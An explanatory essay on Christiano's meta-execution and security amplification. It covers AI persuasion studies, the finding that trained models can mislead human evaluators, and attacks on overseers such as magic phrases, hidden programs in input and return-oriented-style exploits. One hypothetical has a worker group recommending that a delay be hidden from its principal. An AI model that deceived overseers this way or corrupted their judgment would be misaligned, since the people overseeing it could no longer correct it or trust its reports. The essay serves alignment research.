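| Randomly chosen online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with feedback and AI examples | 9.7 |
| AI systems | Written instructions | About 13 |

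The AI systems were more persuasive than humans on all ten topics. The researchers also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments and found nobody who reliably beat the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

Much of this advantage seems to come from volume. The systems wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the systems to roughly a debater's length and speed, they did only as well as the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. This number predicted persuasion very closely across all the human and AI conditions.

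This is partly reassuring for someone worried about superhuman rhetoric. Limiting how much these systems could say removed their lead, so they did not win by finding some sentence that no debater could have written. Even with that limit, they were as persuasive as some of the best human debaters in the world.

It is less clear that the people who changed their minds had made a mistake. Someone who hears 37 relevant facts about a policy perhaps ought to reconsider it, and she might later endorse having changed her mind. But some of the claims were false, and people could hardly tell. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with people's sense that their partner had made things up (0.05, where 1 would be perfect). False claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. A person could therefore remember learning a great deal and approve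 of having changed her mind, though part of what she learned was untrue.

In the fourth experiment, people talked to an AI system or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The fundraisers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity for years, increased donations by about 7 pence per person over the control group. The AI system increased them by about 21 pence.

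These effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither kind of fundraiser had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. The participants were volunteers in paid surveys, talking by text to strangers. The researchers note that a friend or a doctor might be more persuasive than the humans they tested, and that repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect.

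### How much vigilance helps

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has argued that people are more vigilant than gullible. He reasons that people would have stopped listening to one another long ago if listening had usually harmed them, so they weigh what they hear against what they already believe and what they know of the speaker. Some of the evidence above fits this view. Untrained people can often recognise a strong argument, the order of questions hardly changes a firm moral judgment like the one about Push, and most of a clever conversation's effect on someone's politics is gone within a year.

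But checking a claim against one's beliefs is also how belief bias works. A reader who rejects whatever sounds implausible is fairly well protected against a stranger with a bizarre theory, but much less so against an opponent who builds an argument from what she already believes. She will also sometimes reject an argument that is surprising and correct. This second error is harmful for an overseer too, because she consults a more capable system to learn things she didn't expect.

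Knowledge of the subject seems to help only a little. In the political conversations, the AI systems' lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. People may not treat the label as a reason for suspicion, or they may become suspicious and still find the message convincing. None of these experiments warned people more specifically that a system had searched for whatever would persuade them.

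### From a shifted opinion to a corrupted judge

Dai feared inputs that would make a careful person judge badly every time, or even turn her against her task. An average shift of 13 points doesn't show that an argument has this effect, because the average would be the same if everybody moved 13 points or if 13 people in a hundred moved from one end of the scale to the other and the rest didn't move at all. Even in the second case, nobody could tell whether the argument would mislead those 13 people every time or had worked only because they were having a bad day. To find out, researchers would have to show the same argument to several fresh copies of one person, which is impossible with human participants.

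The philosophers and the evaluators who worked for Wen and colleagues came closest to Dai's careful judge of all the people in these studies. Many of the philosophers knew about the bias that affected them. The evaluators were asked to catch errors, and on the reading questions they earned twice as much for a correct verdict. Neither group did well, which is a reason to doubt that training and good intentions will be enough. Still, the philosophers faced questions on which thoughtful people disagree, and the evaluators had only a few minutes each. The researchers also observed only wrong or inconsistent answers to particular questions, and no evaluator is known to have come away wanting to approve faulty programs.

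The attackers were limited as well. In the political experiments, the systems followed general instructions to supply information, and nobody had trained them to find what would persuade a particular listener. The models that learned to mislead evaluators were weak even by 2024 standards. An attacker that combined similar training with the newer systems' abilities, and practised against a detailed model of one overseer, might do much better than any of them, but these experiments don't show how much better.

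Since Christiano measured security by the difficulty of finding a harmful input, the useful experiment would vary how hard the attacker searches and record how often careful judges fail at each level of effort. Wen and colleagues provide two such measurements, one before training and one after. On wrong answers to the reading questions, the failure rate rose from below a half to about two-thirds. Two measurements can't show whether the rate would approach 100% with further search or level off because some readers, given enough time, would catch the mistake however well the system argued.

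## Meta-execution, step by step

The philosophers and evaluators in these experiments all directly read the material that misled them. Meta-execution is an attempt to judge an argument without anyone reading such material directly. Workers pass the argument around in closed parts, open as few of them as they can, and build a verdict from one another's short replies.

The workers carry out the thinking that leads to the decision, and none of them is asked to make it directly. At each step, one worker answers the question of what should happen next.

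### Messages, labels and four operations

Workers handle only *messages*, which are pieces of text that may contain pointers, or labels for other messages. If a worker opens the message "[red] costs more than [blue]", she sees the words "costs more than" and two labels. She can pass either label on without finding out what it stands for. The message behind [red] may contain further labels, so a single line can stand for a library's worth of text.

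Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains the need for pointers with the example of sorting a list of a million items. If workers had to write out everything they passed on, nobody could give the first worker the list. With pointers, she receives something like "the list that starts with [red] and continues with [blue]" and can begin.

A pointer can also stand for a worker. Christiano's example is a request for the smallest item in a list "according to [blue]", where [blue] is a worker who can say which of two things is larger. Nobody has to explain the standard of comparison, because the request includes a worker who can apply it. Similarly, a worker who has read one word can stand in for that word and answer questions about it.

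A worker with a message in front of her can do four things:

- open a label and read the text behind it;
- create a new worker, who has seen nothing yet, and get a label for that worker;
- send a worker a message and see the reply;
- finish, by writing a reply to whoever asked her.

When she writes a message, she can include labels she has never opened. She can also put some of her own words in parentheses, and the recipient sees a label in place of those words.

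### An argument that nobody reads

A commenter in one discussion of meta-execution asked for an example with the exact input, output and sub-questions at each step. The example here is invented, and it leaves out some work that a real run would need. A contractor sends Ana this argument:

> Every pipe laid before 1950 is made of lead. The Mill Street main is a pipe laid in 1940. So the main in Mill Street is lead.

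She asks an automated adviser whether the argument gives her a good reason to believe its conclusion. The adviser runs on meta-execution and stores her request and the argument as a tree of messages.

| Label | Text behind it |
|---|---|
| [black] | an adviser to Ana who has said nothing yet |
| [red] | a request to say yes or no: does [orange] give a good reason to believe its conclusion? |
| [orange] | the argument with first premise [yellow], second premise [green] and conclusion [blue] |
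| [yellow] | every [violet] is [pink] |
| [green] | [brown] is [grey] |
| [blue] | [white] is [teal] |
| [violet] | pipe laid before 1950 |
| [pink] | made of lead |
| [brown] | the Mill Street main |
| [grey] | a pipe laid in 1940 |
| [white] | the main in Mill Street |
| [teal] | lead |

The workers learn nothing about the contents from the colours. Seven workers take part, and each sees only the question she receives, the text she opens and the replies to her own questions.

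| Worker | Question she receives | Text she opens | Her reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What should an agent in state [black] do after receiving input [red]? | Ana's request and the description of the adviser | It should answer "no" |
| 2 | Does [orange] give a good reason to believe its conclusion? | "the argument with first premise [yellow], second premise [green] and conclusion [blue]" | No |
| 3 | Does [blue] follow from [yellow] and [green]? | "[white] is [teal]"; "every [violet] is [pink]"; "[brown] is [grey]" | Yes |
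| 4 | Do [brown] and [white] name the same thing? | "the Mill Street main"; "the main in Mill Street" | Yes |
| 5 | Is everything that is [grey] also [violet]? | "a pipe laid in 1940"; "pipe laid before 1950" | Yes |
| 6 | Is everything that is [pink] also [teal]? | "made of lead"; "lead" | Yes |
| 7 | Is [yellow] true? | "every [violet] is [pink]"; "pipe laid before 1950"; "made of lead" | No |

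Worker 1 opens both labels in her question, creates a new worker and passes on Ana's question with [orange] still closed. She will decide what the adviser says to Ana without reading any of the contractor's argument.

Worker 2 learns only that the argument has two premises and a conclusion. She asks whether the conclusion follows and hears that it does. Then she asks whether the first premise is true and hears that it isn't. An argument with a false premise gives Ana no good reason to believe its conclusion, so Worker 2 replies "no" and doesn't ask about the second premise.

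Worker 3 has the most abstract job. She sees three patterns with the content removed, so she doesn't know what the argument is about. She works out that the conclusion follows if three conditions hold: [white] is another name for [brown], everything that is [grey] is also [violet], and everything that is [pink] is also [teal]. She asks one question about each condition, and each answer is yes.

The argument has 27 words, and no worker sees more than nine of them.

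### Where the workers fall back on intuition

Worker 3 just sees that her pattern is valid. Nobody gave her a rule for deciding this. She could write the pattern down and ask other workers to check it, but they would also have to find some step obvious, or the checking would never end.

Worker 5 could divide her task further by asking one worker to compare the years digit by digit and another to confirm her assumption that something done "in" one year was done "before" any later year. Worker 4 has much less to divide. She judges that the two phrases refer to the same pipe, presumably because she assumes that Mill Street has only one main. If it has two, her answer may be wrong, and nothing she sees suggests that she should check.

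Worker 7 reads the whole first premise and says no because she knows that cities were laying iron mains long before 1950. If she had believed the premise, Worker 2 would have asked about the second one, and the adviser might have told Ana to accept the argument. Christiano's main worry was that people would still have to read arguments directly, and Worker 7 does so, though she reads only a third of the text.

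The procedure handles this argument's logic almost entirely through labels, but does very little to abstract the question of whether the premises are true. Worker 7 could have asked a colleague for "a [violet] that is not [pink]", but the colleague would have had to open both phrases and search her own memory.

### What it costs

In Christiano's version, the first worker starts with a budget of operations, a billion in his example. Opening a label and sending a message each use one operation, while creating a worker and replying use none. The sender of a request gives the recipient part of her budget, and the recipient can return what she doesn't use.

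Suppose Worker 1 starts with 100 operations. She uses two to open labels and one to send Worker 2 a question, and gives him 60 of the rest. Worker 2 uses one to open [orange] and one to ask his first question, and gives 30 to Worker 3. Worker 3 and the three people she consults use 12 of those, so 18 go back to Worker 2. He uses one more to ask about the first premise, and Worker 7 uses three to open text. The run uses 21 operations in total, 15 to open labels and six to send messages, which leaves Worker 1 with 79.

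A worker who runs out of operations must reply at once. If Worker 3 had received only three operations, she could only have opened the three patterns. Christiano's rules would let her reply that she needs more operations and explain why.

Ana could have read the contractor's note herself in ten seconds, whereas the workers, at 20 seconds an operation, would take seven minutes. That is an underestimate, because the contractor's text would not arrive already divided into premises and phrases. In Ought's illustration of the full scheme, the input is a chain of words, and each word is a chain of letters. The Mill Street argument has 125 characters, counting spaces and full stops, so workers who began from single characters would need at least 125 more operations to open them all before anyone could check the reasoning.

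Ought points out that a system can save a worker's response and reuse it whenever the same view comes up again, which would reduce the human work. Worker 3 never learned that the subject was pipes, so her decisions would serve for any argument of the same form. The system could also save the decisions of Workers 1 and 2. These three workers account for 12 of the 21 operations. If the replies came out the same way for the next such argument, only the people who open the actual phrases would have to work.

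Christiano also intended to break things down over multiple rounds of amplification. In one round, workers might divide a thousand-word message into sentences and read whole sentences, and in another they might divide sentences into words. The smaller the task, the more carefully they can do it.

### From a reply to an action

Worker 1's last message is in ordinary English, which a computer can't carry out, so the system has to convert it. It asks a further question, "What string should the agent output?", and gets another message back. Then it asks for the string's first character and for the rest of the string. For each character, it asks for the code number that computers use.

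It reads the number by asking whether it is zero and whether it is even or odd. It then requests half the number, rounded down, and asks the same questions, repeating this until it reaches zero and has all the binary digits. The letters of "no" have the codes 110 and 111. Each code takes 15 questions, so reading the two-letter answer takes 30, not counting the requests for characters and halves.

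This looks very laborious, but it means the software never has to interpret free text. It only has to recognise a few fixed words, such as "yes" and "no", and it asks again if it gets anything else.

The last question is what state the agent should end up in. The answer might be "an adviser who has told Ana that [orange] gives no good reason to believe its conclusion". A state is a message, so the system can store this one unchanged. When Ana writes again, a new Worker 1 will receive the usual question with this message as the state and her new request as the input.

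### The three parts of Christiano's formula

Christiano summarised meta-execution as annotated functional programming plus strong HCH plus a level of indirection. In functional programming, a program computes new values from old ones without altering the old ones. The annotated version supplies the messages that contain labels.

Workers who can use pointers and consult other workers can together carry out any computation that a computer can. Ought's argument for this uses a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each worker performs one step of the machine, so she only has to see the tape at the machine's current position. This shows that limiting workers to small views doesn't by itself rule out any computation. It doesn't show that people could find a division of labour that lets them evaluate a moral argument well, and executing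 one step of a Turing machine takes little human judgment.

*Strong HCH* extends the tree of copies that Ana used for her budget questions. In that tree, she asked a copy a question, read the answer and had no further contact with the copy. In strong HCH, she keeps a label for the copy and can ask it follow-up questions or give the label to someone else. If Worker 2 is uneasy about the "yes" from Worker 3, she can ask which condition Worker 3 was least sure of. Worker 3 remembers the three patterns and might answer that it was whether [brown] and [white] name the same thing. Worker 2 can then ask someone new to check that, still without opening either label.

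The indirection is harder to grasp. None of the seven workers is the adviser Ana believes she is consulting. Worker 1 is asked what an agent in a certain state should do after receiving a certain input, and the workers together decide that agent's next move. Ought describes using such an agent as a worker in a larger task. Wherever that task would have called on a person, the system hides that person's whole situation behind a label. It then asks a separate tree of people what someone in that situation should do, so people only choose steps in someone else's reasoning.

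If Workers 1 to 7 were all agents of this kind, each of the 31 actions in the example (21 charged operations, three creations of new workers and seven replies) would need its own tree. If each tree took 21 operations, as the original run did, the Mill Street argument would take 651 operations.

Readers have found the indirection confusing. Donovan, in *What does “meta-execution without indirection” look like?*, guessed that without it the tree would start from the specific question someone wants answered, instead of the generic question of what an agent should do next. He also asked whether the indirection mainly makes the system more secure while the other two parts mainly make it more capable.

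His guess fits the example. Without the indirection, the run could start with Worker 2 and save three operations, and the labels would hide the contractor's words just as well. The pointers must therefore account for some of any gain in security. The indirection also puts labels in place of everything else that a worker would otherwise read in full, including the request itself and the adviser's memory of earlier conversations. That could matter if an attacker writes the requests.

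### Why nothing may be overwritten

Workers can write new messages, which may reuse parts of old ones, but they can't change existing messages. If Worker 2 asks someone to sort [green], she gets a label for a sorted version, and [green] stays as it was.

The same goes for workers. When Worker 3 replies, the system keeps one version of her who has seen nothing and another who remembers the question and her answer. Worker 2 can write to either version as often as she likes. In the example, Worker 2 created only one new worker and put both of her questions to the version who had seen nothing, so Worker 7 is Worker 3 with no memory of having judged whether the conclusion follows.

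Christiano's rule reduces what a worker must understand about her job. Suppose Worker 5 could edit what she reads, and she changed "1940" to "1904" because she thought it was a typo. Anyone who opened [grey] later would see a different date without knowing it had changed. To know whether the edit was acceptable, Worker 5 would need to know who else used that message and what they expected of it. Programs that overwrite data each have their own conventions about this, but Christiano's workers would have to know a convention that suited every task before they started. If nobody can overwrite anything, a worker only has to answer her question accurately and helpfully. Worker 5 can reply "yes, but I suspect the date is wrong", and Worker 3 can decide what to do about it.

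He conceded that many other designs looked equally good at first sight, and he invited readers to propose one that was as natural. Ought gives a similar rationale, but also sketches a design in which workers may revise earlier work. In a tree like the Mill Street one, a worker's part is over once she has replied, so a mistake by Worker 4 passes up to Ana unless somebody above happens to doubt it. In Ought's alternative, every worker's notes stay open after she has replied. Later workers make small improvements to them, and the system marks whatever depended on the old version for review. This gives workers more chances to find errors, but the system needs some way to choose which notes to improve next, and Ought had only a tentative idea of how budgets would work.

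The rule is also hard to apply to people, since nobody can store a copy of Worker 3 as she was at noon and consult it twice. Ought instead has someone else read the written record of everything Worker 3 had seen and done and answer the follow-up question from that, which loses anything she had in mind but hadn't written down.

### How it differs from other ways of dividing work

Organisations have long split up problems that are too large for one person. If Ana gave the contractor's argument to a committee, every member would read all of it before they discussed it, so a weakness they all shared would affect the whole committee. If she delegated the job to an assistant, he would know what she wanted and why, so unlike Worker 3, he could notice, say, that the contractor sells pipes.

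A crowd-work platform, where strangers are paid small amounts to do small tasks, is a closer comparison. A stranger who is asked whether "the Mill Street main" and "the main in Mill Street" are the same thing sees what Worker 4 sees, and may know as little about the purpose. But the employer who wrote the task would have read the argument and decided how to divide it. In meta-execution, Worker 3 asks Worker 4's question without having read either phrase. The people who plan the work see as little of the argument as the people who carry it out, and nobody sees all of it.

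This makes the workers' habits much more important. A committee can drop a bad agenda once its members see where the discussion is going, but in the Mill Street run, if Worker 3 had forgotten to ask whether the two descriptions of the main matched, nobody else would have had a reason to ask. The workers have to know good ways to break problems down before they start.

### Christiano's own trial

The summer before he published his account of security amplification, Christiano spent a while experimenting with meta-execution in *dwimmer*, his project on metaprogramming (writing programs that write or alter programs). He said this made him significantly more optimistic about claims like the one that people can evaluate an argument through labels. He was ambivalent about whether meta-execution was a practical way to automate programming in the short term, but still thought it fairly plausible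 and one of the more promising AI projects he had seen, though definitely not easy.

He gave no success rates or examples of failed runs in that account, so the trial is mainly evidence of how the procedure felt to its inventor. Programming is also a favourable place to start, because a programmer can run the result and see whether it works. He presented his claims as ones anyone could test, since people can act as the workers and no advanced AI is needed. He also published code for the procedure, with commands that let a reader take a worker's place and choose each step.

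## The case that smaller pieces are harder to attack

Dividing the Mill Street argument meant that most workers didn't see most of it. This protects Ana only if small pieces are harder to use to manipulate people than whole arguments. Otherwise it would be easier for her to have several people read the contractor's note and vote on it.

If five readers each err independently 1% of the time, a majority of them will be wrong in only about 1 in 100,000 cases. But all five will fail if the note exploits a vulnerability they share.

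### What voting can fix

Christiano supposed that one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group of his copies would very rarely contain two who felt it at once, so the others could outvote the one who did. But a clever argument for sabotaging the group would persuade every copy, leaving no honest ones to outvote the rest.

He called an input like this an *attack*. In a later account of security amplification, he defined an attack as a sequence of messages that makes someone stop cooperating with the person she is talking to. Until then she is *corrigible*, meaning she tries to help the people in charge, keeps them informed and leaves them able to correct the system.

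Divided work needs protection against random failures too, because every extra worker adds a chance of failure. Suppose ten workers handle a question, each fails one time in a thousand, and any one failure can ruin the answer. The group then fails about one time in a hundred. If three such groups vote, the result is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, less often than a single worker. But if each worker fails one time in a hundred, the group fails almost one time in ten, and a vote of three groups is wrong about 2.6% of the time, more often than a single worker. Reliability amplification therefore needs workers who are already fairly reliable.

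For questions with no single right answer, Christiano proposed that three copies discuss the question, each suggest an action, and then vote for every suggestion they approve of. He thought this would help if honest copies could recognise good suggestions better than chance. It would fail if one copy was bad and much cleverer than the other two.

None of this helps against an attack that works on everyone. Dai told Christiano that he knew of two ways to secure a computer system, either proving it secure or finding its weaknesses before an attacker does. A proof would need a formal definition of the attacker, which looked very hard to write, and people can't expect to find every weakness that a cleverer attacker could. Christiano hoped for a third way, in which the weaknesses stay undiscovered but become steadily harder to reach.

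### Four premises

His argument concerns *queries*, meaning anything that one can ask in a conversation by text. It has four premises:

1. Workers can divide any query above some minimum level of complexity into pieces.
2. Each piece is simpler than the query it came from.
3. The pieces that are too simple to divide contain no attacks.
4. A group is safe if all its members are.

Suppose the simplest query that can corrupt Ana measures 60 on some scale of complexity, and that workers can always divide a more complex query into pieces at least 3 points simpler. Workers can then divide any query below 63 into pieces below 60, none of which can corrupt the copy who receives it. By the last premise, the whole group stays safe, so the simplest attack on the group measures at least 63.

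If each worker is replaced with a group of this kind, every member can safely handle anything below 63, so the simplest attack on the larger group has a complexity of at least 66. After twenty rounds, this minimum is 120. Christiano hoped to continue until no attack remained at a level of complexity an attacker could feasibly reach.

This starts only when the query is divided into pieces that measure below 60. If a query measures 70, corrupts Ana and can't be divided, somebody has to read it whole, and further rounds change nothing.

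### Mistakes in the division

It is a large question whether people can still do difficult tasks when they divide them as finely as meta-execution requires, but Dai also worried that the division could introduce new flaws. He compared it to programming, because the person who breaks a task into sub-tasks can make mistakes.

In the Mill Street run, only Worker 3 had a reason to ask whether the two descriptions of the main matched. If most people in her place would forget to ask, an attacker can exploit this with arguments that change the subject halfway through. Ana's weakness would then have shifted from how she reads arguments to how her copies plan the reading.

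Programmers often find mistakes of this kind by checking whether the output of one part of a program makes sense. If a translation program produces a garbled sentence, a programmer who speaks the language can notice the error and trace it to its source. A participant in one discussion of Christiano's scheme couldn't see how meta-execution would do this for itself. Worker 2 receives the word "yes" and has little to compare it with. She could open the labels and read the argument to see whether "yes" is plausible, but then she would be exposed to whatever the contractor had written.

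### Measuring complexity

To say that a piece is simpler than its parent, Christiano needed a measure. He imagined someone asking him to pick a query at random. He might type random characters, ask about an event in his life, or sort all possible questions into categories and flip coins to choose among them. He allowed any strategy that wasn't actively malicious. If µ(Q) is the overall chance that he would end up with the query Q, its complexity is

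k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is measured in bits. A query he would pick one time in eight has a complexity of 3 bits, and each further bit halves the chance. The 3-point gain per round in the example above would therefore make the simplest attack eight times rarer with each round. Christiano wanted this kind of growth, in which every round multiplies the difficulty.

A rare query can be easy to produce. Any particular string of 1,000 random letters has a complexity of about 4,700 bits, but anyone can produce such a string by hitting keys. Christiano therefore also measured the complexity of an attacker's method. If the attacker sends Q with probability η(Q), the method's complexity is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all queries. Suppose Christiano's random process types 1,000 random letters 5% of the time. An attacker who always does this makes each string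 at most 20 times as likely as it is under the random process, so his method has a complexity of only about 4 bits. A method that always sends one particular string has a complexity of about 4,700 bits.

Christiano said there was "no way" this was the right definition, and that he expected people to find a better one. He thought an important ingredient would be a way of dividing questions in which the links from sub-questions to their parents form a *small-set expander*, a network where any small group of points has most of its links going outside the group. There then couldn't be a small group of dangerous questions that workers divide only into equally bad questions from the same group.

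The measure is also a poor guide to how quickly a clever attacker could work. Finding a particular 200-bit query at random would take about 2²⁰⁰ draws, but an attacker who understands the reader might write a damaging paragraph of that complexity in an afternoon. So even if every premise held, we would need a further argument to show that a given attacker couldn't find attacks of a given complexity.

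### Keeping the parent hidden

Christiano built division into his random process. Half of the time, he supposed, he would pick a query at random, imagine answering it, and then choose one of the N sub-questions that came up. A sub-question Q′ could arise from several parents, Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and each of them adds to its probability:

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

The divisor is 2N because he uses this strategy half of the time and picks one sub-question out of N. Christiano's example has 16 sub-questions, so the divisor is 32.

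If only one parent could have led to Q′, the formula guarantees only that Q′ is at least 1/32 as likely as that parent, so Q′ could be up to 5 bits more complex. Q′ might have only one possible parent if a worker copied out the contractor's whole note and asked whether its second sentence was true. If 32 equally likely parents could have led to Q′, it is at least as likely as any one of them. With 256 such parents, it is at least eight times as likely as any one of them, so it is at least 3 bits simpler.

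In general, the formula guarantees a simpler piece if the actual parent accounts for less than 1/32 of the combined probability of all the possible parents. Someone who saw only the sub-question then has less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing its parent. Since 32 is 2⁵, the sub-question has to leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent.

The labels hide from a worker which larger question a sub-question came from. In Christiano's example, a worker who receives "when did [a] happen?" can't tell whether the person asking wants to know if [a] helped cause the Great Depression or if it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. In the Mill Street run, Worker 3 saw a pattern that could have come from an argument about almost anything, but Worker 7 read the whole premise about pipes laid before 1950, which narrows the possibilities a lot.

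The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A short, ordinary question may be much more likely than its parent because people often ask it. An attacker can make sub-questions less likely, for instance by filling an argument with invented terms that appear nowhere else. The workers can hide those terms behind labels, but someone eventually has to read each definition, and hardly any other parent question could lead to that sub-question.

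### How simple is safe?

Christiano considered a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher whom others had briefed on every danger they could think of. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries (about 27 bits) would contain no attack on such a person, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He didn't know where between the two attacks would begin to appear.

A list of only 100 words allows 10⁸ possible four-word messages and 10³⁰ possible fifteen-word messages. By this crude standard, Christiano trusted a careful person with a phrase but not with a long sentence. His figures are hunches, although he thought people could actually test a hundred million queries.

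In Christiano's later account, an attack has to make people stop cooperating. By that standard, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's disease question does not refute him. Changing a few words was enough to turn a minority for the gamble into a large majority, but the philosophers who answered inconsistently were still trying to answer well. It is much harder to imagine a brief question that would make a careful person stop cooperating.

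This makes the premise about simple pieces more plausible and the conclusion weaker. Ana would have a group whose members all want to help her but could still be honestly mistaken. Dai asked for instructions that would let people handle arguments safely and correctly, and this version of the argument is mostly about safety. In 2016 Christiano had used a broader idea of bad behaviour, roughly failing to do even approximately what people want. On that reading, a short question that reliably misleads people can count as an attack if the mistake is serious enough, which makes the premise much harder to believe.

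### A phrase that disables its reader

One attack Christiano used to test meta-execution is a magic phrase. He imagined a person who fails badly whenever she sees the words "not playing solitaire". To make the case harder, he supposed that merely thinking of the phrase makes her fail. If the letters reached her one at a time, she might get as far as "not playing so", guess the rest, and fail. She doesn't know she has this weakness, so she can't deliberately avoid the phrase.

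In meta-execution, a person starts with a label for a list of characters. Copies of that person put the characters together into words, and one copy stands in for each word. Other copies then work out what the sentence means. They might represent it as "[x] satisfies [y]", where [y] stands for "does not satisfy [z]" and [z] for "is currently performing [w]". One copy reads "playing" and another reads "solitaire", but no copy has to read the two words together.

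This fits the complexity argument quite well. If people picked words uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 10,000, a single word would have about 13 bits of complexity and a particular three-word phrase about 40. The single word would be well inside the range where Christiano felt safe, and the phrase would be in the range where he was unsure.

But workers also write their own messages. An attacker could describe a man sitting beside an untouched pack of cards and hope that a worker sums up the scene using the harmful phrase. Christiano proposed that workers treat the input with suspicion and make some choices at random, so that an attacker can't force them to produce any particular unusual phrase.

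Suppose a worker picks at random from 1,000 equally natural ways to describe the scene, and only one of them contains the phrase. The attack then works one time in a thousand. Copies that choose their words independently no longer all fail together, so voting can help. With three copies, at least two fail only about 3 times in a million. Over 10,000 such steps, a single worker at each step would use the phrase about ten times. With three voters at each step, only about 3% of runs would contain a step that went wrong. This assumes that a copy who fails can do no more than cast a bad vote. Randomness therefore changes the problem from one of security to one of reliability, which Christiano had a better idea how to solve.

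The method doesn't work for someone who fails on a common phrase. If Ana failed whenever she saw "one more", her copies would keep failing even without an attacker. Christiano thought it fair to give up in that case, because security amplification needs a reasonably secure person to start with.

A magic phrase is also an easy test, because it does harm only when particular words appear together. Paraphrasing or dividing the sentence removes the danger and keeps the meaning. A misleading argument is often dangerous because of its meaning, so a faithful paraphrase may preserve the danger. Christiano acknowledged that handling individual words differently would not protect anyone from an unreasonably compelling argument.

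### An intuition that nobody can divide

Some judgments don't seem to have parts. People can hear a question in twenty seconds and know what they think, but can't say why. Christiano supposed that most of these reactions are sound and a few are extremely unreliable. For example, a person might panic at a thought experiment about torture in a computer simulation and give an irrational answer. An attacker could build an argument whose most important step depends on one of the unreliable reactions.

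Workers can't divide such a step, so Christiano proposed safeguards around it. They could put many random variants of the question to different copies, in case one phrasing causes the trouble. They could also look at the question through labels and ask whether there is any reason to distrust intuition here, or compare reactions to a range of similar cases and draw a conclusion from all of them. Finally, they could treat the reaction as evidence, not proof. If a thought experiment convinces a copy that some action is extraordinarily important, the others can take that seriously without acting on it immediately.

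The group would learn from random variants of the disease question that the wording was driving the answers, but not which answer was right.

Variants of the question would help much less with Coppée, the professor who taught that a face of a die becomes likelier the longer it goes without coming up. He would presumably make the same mistake with coins or lottery numbers, so his copies would agree on every variant. Christiano recognised that varying the question doesn't fix cases where the core intuition is itself the weakness. Asking for reasons to distrust the intuition might help, but only if one of the workers, who are all copies of Coppée, realises that past rolls don't affect the next one.

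Christiano wasn't sure what reason anyone would have to still call an intuition a vulnerability if it survived all of these checks. Coppée's lost bets would be a good enough reason, but an intuition about what is worth wanting may never be tested that way.

### Safe workers in an unsafe group

Even if no worker ever reads anything that corrupts her, the group can still do something that none of its members would have approved of. Christiano gave the example of a worker who asks two innocent-sounding questions. She first asks "What does the user want?" and, after receiving a description of the user's values, asks "What behavior is best according to those values?"

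Ana's group might learn that she wants few burst pipes at a low cost, and store this behind the label [plum]. A worker who has never heard of Ana then has to find the plan that best satisfies [plum]. He works out that she may cancel the project if she hears about a delay, and that the pipes will end up in better shape if she doesn't hear, so he recommends hiding the delay from her. He has answered his question honestly, and the worker who described her wishes made no mistake about the pipes. But [plum] left out her wish to know what is happening and to be able to change her mind. The group is now pursuing a description of Ana's values instead of helping her.

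Christiano thought that sensible workers could avoid this only if they also understood which kinds of optimisation lead a group away from the people it serves, and didn't use them. He found it conceivable that a sufficiently paranoid person could do this already, but he was counting mainly on progress in the theory.

Dai doubted that a system could learn corrigibility from small pieces. The Mill Street run suggests why this could be hard. Worker 4 doesn't know that Ana exists, so she can't decide to keep Ana informed. At best she can answer her own question helpfully and trust the people above her to keep Ana in mind. Christiano offered $10,000 in prizes for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and he awarded half of it to Dai for this line of criticism.

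He gave another $3,000 to a commenter who argued that security amplification was harder than it looked. The commenter started from the fact that meta-execution can carry out any computation, as Ought's Turing machine example also showed. A particular group of workers can probably do the same if it is useful for general questions. In that case, an attacker may be able to hide a program in the input and get the group to run it without corrupting any of the workers. For example, one worker might look up a symbol, another replace it, and a third move to the next, and together they would write a message that harms Ana.

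*Return-oriented programming* is a close parallel from computer security. The attacker can't add code to a program, but he gains some control over the order in which pieces of its existing code run, and he combines harmless pieces to do what he wants. The commenter also relayed another participant's point that workers who see very little may be less likely to notice such an attack. The group might then lose as much security as its members gain.

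This objection shows that such an attack is possible in principle, but gives little indication of how hard it would be to find. In the Mill Street run, people only judge the contractor's note, and nobody follows instructions in it. A group with broader duties would have more trouble treating its input only as something to judge. If Ana asks it to carry out the plan in [orange] and report what happens, it has to follow instructions from the input.

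Christiano also worried about selection within a very large group. If workers keep reusing whatever ideas and methods seem to succeed, they are in effect selecting among them, and he thought the ones that survived might come to pursue goals of their own. He expected security and reliability amplification to help, since they can work on groups as well as individuals, but he found the problem confusing and said he lacked the tools to analyse it.

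### Why meta-execution can't work alone

Christiano wrote in his later note that it was now clear meta-execution could not work on its own, but he didn't say why. His other writing suggests two possible explanations, and it isn't clear which he had in mind.

People have some abilities they can't divide into smaller tasks. Dai pointed out that a translator may know how to translate a sentence without being able to explain how, and Christiano conceded that workers who never saw whole sentences would translate worse. He proposed accepting the loss and letting the group consult outside help, such as a dictionary or a human expert. The group would then have to decide how much to trust that help, which brings back part of the security problem.

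The other is that workers who are each safe may be dangerous as a group. Dividing a question into harmless pieces doesn't show which combinations are harmful, so meta-execution would at least need a theory of corrigibility as well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, made a more general objection to Christiano's approach in a critique on the website of MIRI, an alignment research institute. He wrote that Christiano's replies answered some of his objections individually but seemed to make other difficulties worse. He could not see any single way of filling in the details that would make the whole scheme work.

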